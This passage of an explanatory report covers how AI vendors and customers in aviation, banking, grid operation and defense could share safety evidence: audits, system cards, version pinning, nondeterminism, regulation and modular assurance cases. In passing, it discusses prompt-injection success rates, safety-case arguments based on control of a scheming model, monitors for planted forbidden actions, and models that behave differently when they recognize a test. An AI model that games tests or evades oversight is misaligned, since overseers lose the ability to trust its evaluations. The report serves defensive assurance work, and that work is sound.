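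Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B is perhaps the best example of one product passing two very different kinds of review. Aircraft equipment makers had used the operating system at level A under the aviation standard, and in 2008 the US evaluation scheme certified it at level 6+ under the Common Criteria. The certificate covered one version on one type of computer card with a particular processor. Green Hills could show both sets of reviewers the same small piece of software, but it needed a separate security evaluation because the aviation reviewers hadn't assessed whether the software could resist determined attackers.

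### How a base model compares

The components that moved successfully between sectors were small and stable. Their developers had specified what each component did and the conditions under which the evidence applied. A base model does badly on most of these points, though a vendor could improve some of them.

| Feature | Small operating system | Base model as usually sold | What the vendor could change |
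|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to examine | Perhaps 10,000 lines in its core | Billions of parameters | Very little without making a different product |
| Stable | One version may serve for many years | A new version every few weeks or months | Keep one version unchanged for customers who need it |
| Fully specified | Defined inputs, outputs and error codes for each function | No definition of a correct answer for most requests | Specify a few narrow tasks |
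| Stated assumptions | Processor, memory and settings | General warnings and rules on use | List the languages, document types and lengths it has tested |

Reviewers can read 10,000 lines of code, but they cannot read a model's parameters in the same way. Training a much smaller model for each task would remove the reason for sharing one model across sectors, so the vendor would have to rely on evidence about what the shared model does.

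Stability is the easiest feature to supply, but keeping old versions running costs money and wouldn't suit a defense department that wants the newest model.

Specification is the hardest. The developer of an operating system can state that a request for memory either succeeds within a fixed time or returns a particular error code, and can test both outcomes. Nobody can write a similar statement for "advise the planner about next week's outages". A vendor could write one for a smaller task, such as finding every date in an English work order of up to two pages and returning it as year, month and day. Testers in all four sectors could agree on the right answers, at least for unambiguous dates.

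Specifying the task narrowly still wouldn't make it a separate component. Two programs on PikeOS have separate memory, so a fault in one shouldn't change the other. In a language model, the same parameters process the date, the rest of the work order and any instruction hidden in it. A model that had read 10,000 test dates correctly might misread the next one because of a sentence elsewhere on the page.

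The vendor could state assumptions about the text its model will read, but its customers would have trouble checking them. An avionics engineer can look at a circuit board and confirm that it has the right processor. But some of the people who supply a bank's files are trying to launder money, so the bank can't confirm that none of tomorrow's 10,000 files contains a sentence written to mislead the model.

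## What can be checked once, at the vendor?

A vendor can invite outsiders to examine its company, computers and base model, then send the results to every customer, but it can't inspect the files its bank customer will receive tomorrow. Most of the evidence vendors now produce this way concerns security, management or catastrophic risk, and very little of it shows how often the model makes mistakes such as misreading a date.

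### Certificates for the company and its computers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to handle its AI risks. An auditor might pick the vendor's latest release, ask who assessed its effects on people, and check that the right manager signed the assessment before launch. The auditor can do this without testing the model. A company can also draw on the standard without being audited. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach to the most serious risks, but that doesn't by itself mean an auditor has checked OpenAI against it.

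SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls. In a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If the vendor's rule is to cancel a departing employee's access within a day, the auditor might choose 40 people who left and look up when each one lost access. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity.

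The auditor judges processing integrity against the vendor's own commitments, which may not include accuracy. If the vendor promised only that every request would get a complete answer, the auditor could confirm that 10,000 files went in and 10,000 recommendations came out without checking whether any were right.

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services that hold federal data. Under its traditional procedure, an independent assessor checks about 320 security controls for a service at the Moderate level and 410 at the High level.

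| Document | Claim it supports | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a working process for managing AI risks | The bank, when it reviews the supplier; the other three as background |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The listed controls worked during the stated period | The bank and the grid operator; an airline that sends flight data to the vendor |
| FedRAMP authorization | The service protects federal data at the stated level | The armed service, as a starting point for military accreditation; the other three as supporting evidence |

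With a SOC 2 report, customers don't each have to ask the vendor the same questions about passwords and backups. The grid operator could use it in the supplier assessment that CIP-013 requires, but would still need its own records of the model's configuration and of who can access the servers. The FAA would get the least from any of the three, because it wants evidence about the software's function.

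A vendor could hold all three and keep them after an update that made its model misread one date in 50. Accountants have started to address this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. If a vendor replaced its model every six weeks, about half of its versions would be released and replaced between tests.

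### System cards and capability tests

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what protections the developer has added. OpenAI publishes these results before release and also has outside parties test its most capable models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

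Capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concludes that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

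That finding would give a grid operator a good reason to let the outage assistant read the request database and nothing else on the control center's network. An armed service would want to know it for both attack and defense. But it wouldn't help an airline judge advice about altitudes.

Another difference is that testers looking for dangerous abilities want to see the model's best performance. If it breaks into a protected system once in 100 attempts, it has shown that it can, and an attacker can keep trying. Customers in the four sectors mostly need to know how often the model does badly on ordinary work, since one that misreads one date in 100 might be too unreliable to plan outages.

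Tests of resistance to attack are more widely useful, because all four customers give the model text that somebody else wrote. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model specially written text to get around its safeguards. In developers' own tests of major models released up to July 2025, attacks had been succeeding less often, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

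The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, 50% in ten tries would mean about 7% in one, so two system cards could report 7% and 50% for equally vulnerable models. The higher figure is more relevant to the bank, because a money launderer can put a different hidden instruction in each of ten payments. But the launderer doesn't see the model's recommendation, and so learns less from a failed attempt than a tester does.

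Bengio and colleagues also found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Developers release models so quickly that researchers have little time to collect data under realistic conditions. A developer chooses most of the tests reported in its own system card, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

The thresholds can change too. In an earlier version of its rules, OpenAI described two internal documents: a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are strong enough. An internal group reviews both before the company's leaders decide on a release. By August 2026, the company was rewriting those rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A customer that compares this year's system card with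 last year's needs to check that "Critical" is defined the same way in both.

A vendor could add figures its customers lack, such as error rates for reading dates, part numbers and amounts in documents of different lengths. Publishing the test files too would let a bank see whether they resembled its own documents.

### Developers' own safety cases

A system card reports results, while a safety case has to explain why those results make a particular activity acceptable. Buhl and colleagues were among the researchers who proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. In March of that year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had sorted the possible arguments into four types in *Safety Cases*:

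- inability: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe;
- control: it might try, but the safeguards around it would prevent one;
- trustworthiness: it could cause one, but would behave well anyway;
- deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest safety argument to test, but the first to stop working as models improve. After the Astra finding, OpenAI could no longer rely on this argument for cyberattacks.

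In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any developer continues a large training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

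The most detailed current example is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release, 日本時事新聞 reports. The first three columns below come from that report.

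| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | What a customer could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | Very little, because the customer's own system has different walls |
| Internal use | Employees, for real work | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters and monitoring | Findings on how the model behaves with real tools, if OpenAI shares them |
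| Public release | People and companies outside | Alignment, filters and investigation after the event | Tests of alignment and filters, if the customer uses the same ones |

OpenAI considers alignment alone too unreliable to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation at that stage. That makes sense for a training run, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to connect the finished model to a maintenance database. The customer has to rely more on the model's good behavior or build new barriers.

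Protections at the last stage don't cover every customer either. OpenAI looks for misuse by combining information from several accounts, which requires access to those accounts' activity. If an armed service runs a model on classified computers and the vendor can't see its prompts, as with Anthropic's Claude, the service has to do that monitoring itself. It could still use the alignment tests if it had the same model.

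The safety case also concerns upstream safety, meaning the dangers of the model in general. The grid operator could cite it as support, but would still need to show that planners catch a clash between two outages when the model misses it.

### Keeping the tested version

A test result may not apply to a later version, so customers need a way to keep using the version that the vendor tested. With version pinning, the customer's program specifies a dated version, which the vendor promises to keep supplying until an announced date. If the program instead requests "the latest model", the version it receives can change overnight.

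The answers also depend on the software around the model, so naming the model isn't enough. Vendors may compress the parameters to make a model cheaper to run, revise the standing instructions it receives before each request, or replace a filter that blocks certain replies. A careful customer would ask the vendor to keep all of these fixed, or at least to announce each change.

The software around a model can significantly affect its answers. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three separate faults in its servers had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer documents. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of that model's requests. Pinning Sonnet 4 by name didn't protect customers from this fault.

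A vendor can make pinning easier to verify by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameter file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The bank can't do this for a file on the vendor's computers, but an outside auditor could use fingerprints to compare the tested file with the one in service. The vendor could keep a similar record of the software and settings, and give every customer a number that changes whenever the parameters, software or settings do.

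Certificates concern the organization, so they don't depend on pinning, but they reveal less about the model than shorter-lived evidence does. An ISO 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A vendor that released a model every six weeks would go through 26 models in that time.

### Same prompt, different answer

Even a pinned model can give different answers to the same request, partly by design. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it usually picks at random among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the answer should be the same every time.

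On a shared server, an AI model often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100 and four 0.4s. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100, then does the same three more times and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then adds the 100 and rounds 101.6 to 102.

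Suppose this sum is the score for "April", and the score for "March" is 101. The model writes "March" if the computer adds in the first order and "April" if it adds in the second. Real computers keep more digits, so this happens only when two scores are extremely close. But a long answer contains hundreds of choices, and one different word can change the rest of the answer.

The order changes because servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The program divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The bank's file might share a batch with three other requests at night and 60 at noon. The bank can therefore get a different recommendation from the same model and the same file because of other customers' requests.

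Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so a different answer isn't necessarily worse.

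He and colleagues then rewrote the affected calculations so that the computer always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out the same, but the calculations ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% with their own version.

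If cost rises in proportion to time, a customer whose requests use $100,000 of computing a month would pay about $134,000 at SGLang's figure, or $162,000 at the 42-second figure. Vendors and customers would have to decide which uses justify the extra cost. It might be worthwhile for the maintenance planner, because investigators could later reproduce the exact answer that postponed an inspection. They could do so only if the slower mode was on when the planner gave that answer and they had the old version of the model and the complete request.

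Repeatable output also makes tests more sensitive. Suppose a vendor replays 3,000 recorded requests after a security patch. If rounding alone changes 1% of the answers, the vendor will see about 30 differences and could easily overlook five more that the patch caused. With repeatable output, only those five would appear. The vendor could instead replay the requests several times before and after the patch and compare the averages. This is cheaper and may be good enough for the bank.

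Repeatability depends on the hardware and software as well as the order of addition. A new type of processor can bring back the differences, so the vendor has to keep all three the same. The request must also match exactly. If the grid operator's program adds the current time to each prompt, no two requests will match.

### The EU's duties on model vendors

Most of the rules in the four sectors bind the customer, but the EU AI Act also has duties for companies that supply general-purpose models in the European market, wherever they are based. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Vendors have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

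A vendor must keep technical documents for the Commission's AI Office, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give information to downstream builders, the companies that build the model into their own systems. The minimum includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the release date, the rules on acceptable use and the license;
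- the software and hardware that the model needs;
- the types of input and output, and their maximum length;
- the type and origin of the data, and how the vendor selected it.

The vendor must tell builders enough to understand the model's capabilities and limits, but the minimum list of required information doesn't include error rates. A bank could learn that the model accepts documents of up to 500 pages without learning how often it misreads amounts late in a long document. Vendors that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also promise to answer builders' reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused.

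Vendors of the most powerful models have additional duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Vendors must test these models for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to explain how its practices match these duties and those in California's law on frontier AI.

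The AI Office can demand the documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so if the documents leave doubts. Under the code, vendors of the most powerful models also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These evaluators would look at risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They wouldn't check whether an outage assistant notices a clash, and their work doesn't produce a certificate that a grid operator could use in place of that check.

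The four customers would benefit unequally. A European bank or grid operator that builds its own assistant has a right to the builders' information. An aircraft equipment maker could use the same documents, but the Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. The Act also excludes systems built solely for military use, so an armed service would have to rely on its contract. American customers have no right to the information unless they offer a system in Europe, but a vendor that has already written the documents could give them a copy at almost no cost.

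### The White House accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adds no regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
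2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI. Microsoft, which supplies MISO, isn't among them. A grid operator that buys from Microsoft may still get a signatory's model, but the accord wouldn't cover the service that Microsoft has built around it.

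The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

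Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to check. The standards may also differ between companies. The White House calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, but until those exist, favorable audits of two companies might not mean the same thing.

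Auditors' qualifications are another gap. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm that helped design a control could end up judging it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Customers in aviation, banking and defense would need to know whether the vendor's auditor met their sector's expectations about independence.

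A new arrangement at OpenAI could answer some of these objections. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Since the accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, an organization like these might fill the role. OpenAI has also backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

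An auditor under the accord could test many controls directly. For instance, OpenAI says it can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, and an auditor could give the order and time the response. The auditor could also plant a few forbidden actions in a training environment and count how many the monitors caught. But the accord gives the auditor no reason to run the bank's 1,000 laundering files or ask the model for a cruise level. The audit reports go to the board committee, so a customer would have to negotiate access to them in its contract.

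## How would a shared assurance case be built?

The vendor's audits and test results help a bank or an airline only if somebody connects them to a claim about the system it will run. One way to do this is to split the assurance case, with the vendor writing a core module about the base model and each customer writing a sector module about its own application. A contract between the two modules matches each assumption the customer makes about the model to a guarantee from the vendor.

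The idea of a modular safety case comes from aircraft computers. Manufacturers once gave each function its own box, then began moving many functions onto shared computers, an approach called integrated modular avionics. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, pointed out that certification relied on engineers defining a complete, fixed system and writing one safety case for it. But the main attraction of shared computers was that their configuration could change during the aircraft's life. With a modular case, engineers can replace one part without rewriting the others, as long as the new part still meets its contract.

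A general AI vendor has a similar problem, because it may release a new model every few weeks to customers whose own systems change slowly.

### The notation in words

Engineers often draw assurance cases in goal structuring notation, for which ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) is the reference document. A goal is a claim that is either true or false, such as "planners release no schedule without the engineering study". A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one, and a solution points to a piece of evidence, such as a log. Engineers note the context and their assumptions beside a claim to show where it applies.

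Modular cases need a few more symbols:

- A module, drawn as a folder, holds one argument.
- A public goal is one that its author lets other modules use.
- An away goal is a reference in one module to a public goal that another module supports.
- A goal "to be supported by contract" stays open in its own module, and a separate contract names the outside goal that supports it.

The choice between an away goal and a contract affects how easily a customer can change vendors. An away goal in the bank's module ties its argument to one vendor's document, whereas a contract lets the bank switch vendors by writing a new contract and leaving its module mostly unchanged.

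The notation also has a symbol for a defeater, which is an explicit counter-argument. In the machine-readable vocabulary on the website of the research institute fortiss, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any element of the case, including its assumptions.

### From the model to the system

In McDermid and colleagues' terms, the core module is mostly upstream work and the sector modules are downstream work. Upstream testers measure what a model can do, adjust it and measure again. Downstream engineers trace how a fault could lead to harm in a particular setting, then design the system so that no single fault is enough to cause harm.

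McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting them through classes of deviation, meaning general ways in which a model departs from what people intended. Safety engineers already use similar guide words for chemical plants, asking what would happen if a pipe had no flow when it should, flow when it shouldn't, too much flow or the wrong substance. A model that reads dates could similarly miss a date, invent one or get one wrong. The vendor could measure how often each error occurs, and the grid operator could work out what each would do to an outage schedule. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative.

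They are also wary of assessing a component without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle with one motor for each front wheel. Analyzing all the possible arrangements was harder than analyzing an actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its vendor should make claims about only a few named tasks.

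Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, set out a complete structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the work comes from the University of York, where McDermid also works. It has four layers, shown here with examples for the bank:

| Layer | Main claim | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The people affected share the benefits, remaining risks and limits on their autonomy fairly | Customers with foreign names don't face more investigations for the same conduct |
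| System | The whole system stays safe enough throughout its life, inside and outside its intended conditions | The bank still meets its reporting deadline when the model is unavailable |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements that the system places on it | The model recognizes each known laundering method |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | The model doesn't help an attacker break into the bank |

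Each layer supports the one above it. A system argument can rest on a general-purpose or purpose-specific model argument, and a purpose-specific model argument can draw on a general-purpose one.

York's general-purpose layer mainly concerns dangerous abilities, so the core module below adds rates of ordinary errors.

One of York's medical examples shows what an integrator (a company that builds a supplier's model into its own system) loses without access to the model. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses of a drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended a large, sudden change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers changed the training to penalize such changes, and the figure fell to 8%. A hospital that rented a closed model could have found the problem from patient records and the model's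 answers, but it couldn't have retrained the model. It would have needed conventional software to block large changes.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What’s Your Context*, build on the BIG argument for companies that put closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. Without seeing inside the model, such a company can still show:

- how often the model is wrong on the company's own cases;
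- that conventional software blocks the most harmful errors;
- how often people catch the others;
- that the work can continue safely without the model.

The company can't show why the model makes a particular error, or that the model's training covered the conditions the company cares about. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the supplier may also change the model after it has been tested.

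### A vendor's case that a customer couldn't use

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use a real vendor's safety case as part of a customer's safety case. The customer was an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. It wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. Over 12 weeks, four team members played safety experts and decision-makers.

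Google DeepMind had published a case arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. RobotCorp couldn't rely on it, partly because the claim covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight of its AI agents. As Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Objections to the case from both its authors and outside reviewers also remained unresolved.

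The team then designed its own controls and scaled back the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. Its draft claim would be valid for three months. If the vendor updated the model in that time, RobotCorp would have to validate the new version before letting it add code to products again.

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply safety cases written for use as components, as suppliers in other safety-critical markets do. Each safety case would state the conditions under which each claim holds, what the customer must do, and how the model can fail. It would also tie test results to an identified configuration. Barrett and colleagues say developers don't currently offer such safety cases.

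Customers may not have enough bargaining power to insist on a shared assurance case. The think tank interface points out that carmakers can usually demand extensive certification from suppliers, while large AI companies tend to dictate terms to small European firms. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems that combine several suppliers' parts, also finds that customers are poorly equipped to examine the problems they inherit. A large bank or an armed service would have more influence than a start-up, and the four sectors would have still more if they all asked for the same document.

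### Six core claims

Here is a core module for the vendor in the running example. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | What the vendor guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Every request that names version 7.2 reaches the parameters, software and settings that the vendor tested, until the end of 2027 | An outside auditor compares fingerprints of the tested and running files |
| Measured error | In typed English documents of up to two pages, the model misreads at most 12 dates, 8 amounts and 30 codes in every 10,000 of each | Tests on 10,000 dates, 10,000 amounts and 10,000 codes |
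| Security | Only authorized staff can see customers' text, and nobody trains a model on it; a hidden instruction changes the answer in at most 1 in 100 attempts | A SOC 2 report and attack tests by outsiders |
| Notice of change | Customers get 90 days' notice before the vendor changes or withdraws the version, and five days' notice of urgent server patches | The sales contract and records of past changes |
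| Incident disclosure | The vendor tells every affected customer within 72 hours of confirming a fault that pushes an error rate above its limit, unless the law forbids it | The sales contract and a yearly exercise |
| Known limits | The vendor lists the conditions in which it found more errors or ran no tests | Results broken down by type of document |

In the tests, the model misread six dates, three amounts and 20 codes. The guaranteed limits are higher than the test error rates because a lucky test can make a model look better than it is. With six date errors in 10,000, the vendor can be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar documents is below 12 in 10,000.

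The list of known limits would be the most useful page for many customers. It might state that the vendor hasn't tested handwriting, that the model reads 03/04 as March 4 because the tests used American dates, and that it sometimes confuses O and 0 in codes longer than ten characters.

The six claims don't include "the model is safe", because the vendor can't know what a wrong date would do in a control room. Each claim also expires, so when version 7.3 arrives, the vendor has to repeat the measurements, and customers who switch have to check their contracts again.

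### The bank module

The bank's main claim is that it detects and reports suspicious transactions at least as well with the assistant as its staff did alone. This comparison needs a sound baseline, but Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated ones that nobody formally certified. The bank would therefore have its investigators work through the same 1,000 test files as the assistant. If they catch 70% of the laundering cases and the assistant catches 75%, the claim holds on those files, but the bank also learns that its old process missed 30% of the cases.

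The argument goes through the ways in which the bank could fail and has a claim for each:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant passes on files for each of 50 known laundering methods | At least 18 of the 20 test files for each method reach an investigator | Bank |
| The bank discovers methods it didn't know about | Daily rechecks of 200 closed files; information from police and other banks | Bank |
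| The assistant reads dates and amounts well enough | Measured error, plus a check on the bank's own files | Both |
| A hidden instruction in a payment can't get a file closed | Attack tests, plus software that removes free text or sends the file to staff | Both |
| Customer data stays confidential | Security report, plus limits on what the bank sends | Both |
| Investigators don't accept bad recommendations out of habit | The share of deliberately wrong recommendations they catch | Bank |
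| The bank meets its 30-day reporting deadline during an outage | An exercise without the assistant | Bank |
| Independent reviewers can stop the launch or an update | Their written authority and examples of its use | Bank |
| The version in use is the version the bank tested | Version and notice of change | Vendor |
| The bank hears about relevant faults that other customers find | Incident disclosure | Vendor |

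The bank needs its own protection against hidden instructions because the vendor's figure of 1 successful attack in 100 attempts is too high to rely on alone. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one success.

The two sides of the contract on dates and amounts match only once they use the same measure. The vendor counts errors per date, while the bank cares about errors per file. Suppose a typical file contains 20 dates and 20 amounts, and the bank can accept a misreading in up to 5% of files. At the vendor's limits, at most 2.4% of files would contain a misread date and at most 1.6% a misread amount. At most 4% of files would therefore contain a misreading, which is within the bank's limit.

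| Point | What the bank assumes | What the vendor guarantees | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Typed English files of up to two pages | The same | Yes, if staff handle longer files |
| Errors | A misreading in at most 5% of files | Limits that imply at most 4% | Yes |
| Version | 7.2 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Time to retest | 30 days | 90 days | Yes |

The 5% limit also needs a reason. Suppose the bank altered one date or amount in each of its 1,000 test files, and the recommendation changed in ten. If the model misread something in 400 of the day's 10,000 files, about four recommendations would be wrong as a result. The bank can compare those four with the mistakes its staff make now.

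Meeting the conditions also costs money. If 800 of the 10,000 daily files are longer than two pages, staff would spend about 67 hours a day on them at five minutes each. The bank might instead pay the vendor to test the product on longer documents, or run those tests itself.

Before relying on the contract, the bank should have people mark every date and amount in 500 of its own files, 20,000 items in all. If the vendor's limits hold, the bank would expect the model to misread no more than about 20 of them. If it misread 60, the bank's files would be too different from the vendor's test documents, and the contract would fail even though the vendor had told the truth.

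### The cruise-level module

The airline's main claim is that the adviser's failures have at most a minor effect on safety when crews use it on a tablet during cruise. The airline's software supplier uses conventional software to calculate the flight level, so the language model only handles questions and explanations.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet never displays a level above the aircraft's maximum | Tests of the conventional software | Software supplier |
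| The weight and temperature in the calculation come from the aircraft's systems | Design review and tests of the data connection | Software supplier |
| The calculation uses the current wind forecast | Tests on recorded forecasts | Software supplier, after a failed contract |
| The explanation doesn't mention a different level from the display | Software that compares the two and suppresses the text if they differ | Software supplier |
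| Crews notice a misleading explanation | Simulator sessions with deliberately bad explanations | Airline |
| Crews can do without the adviser | Procedures and practice with the tablet switched off | Airline |
| The version in use is the version the airline tested | Version and notice of change | Vendor |
| The airline hears about relevant faults that other customers find | Incident disclosure | Vendor |

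In an early draft, the supplier planned to have the language model read each wind forecast's valid time, and to rely on the vendor's figure for reading dates. The vendor tested dates in ordinary English documents, but American wind forecasts give the time in a code. "040600Z" means 06:00 universal time on the fourth of the month, and a reader who expected an ordinary date might take it for April 6, 2000. The vendor's guarantee doesn't cover this code, so the contract fails.

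The supplier could write a few lines of conventional software to read the code, which would be quicker than having the vendor test 10,000 forecasts and add the code to the core module. The software can read the code correctly every time because the format is fixed. This approach removes the need for a contract, and the vendor supplies even less of the airline's argument.

If an equipment maker wanted to put the adviser in the instrument panel, other contracts would fail. For example, the FAA asks for complete training data, but the vendor does not claim that its data is complete.

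### The other two customers, and the vendor's share

For the outage planning aid, the grid operator's argument still rests mainly on the engineering study, provided the study takes its list of outages from the original requests. The operator also has to show that planners never skip the study and can schedule outages by hand. The vendor helps show that the aid reads dates correctly, resists hidden instructions and protects sensitive details.

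For the maintenance planner, the armed service claims that its units have at least as many vehicles ready and that no inspection is delayed past its legal limit. Its main evidence is the software check on inspection dates, the trial with a maintenance unit and the test with planted postponements. The vendor's figure for codes is only partly useful, because the vendor warns in its list of limits about codes longer than ten characters, and NATO stock numbers have 13 digits. The testers therefore have to measure performance on stock numbers themselves.

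Counting the supporting claims in each module gives a rough idea of the vendor's share:

| Module | Vendor alone | Vendor and customer | Customer and its suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Cruise level | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Outage planning | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Maintenance planning | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All four | 8 | 8 | 18 | 34 |

The vendor fully supports about a quarter of the claims and helps with another quarter. This doesn't save customers a quarter of the work, because a trial with a maintenance unit takes far longer than reading an auditor's report. In every module, the vendor alone supports the same two claims, that the version hasn't changed and that customers will hear about faults. These claims keep the customers' own tests from going out of date unnoticed, but they don't show that any of the four uses is acceptable.

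### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, where they look for evidence that supports the conclusion and explain away the rest. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

A shared case could make this worse, because the vendor wants to sell the model and the bank wants the savings, so both have a reason to accept a contract that only nearly matches.

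Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021, partly addresses this problem. Its users build the positive argument, search for defeaters, record the outcome of each, and assess the doubts that remain. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible objection would overturn the conclusion. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues listed 18 defeaters. One was that an AI agent might act faster than its overseers could respond, however visible its actions were. The team rated it high in severity and left it unresolved.

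For the bank's contract on dates and amounts, the record might look like this:

| Defeater | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
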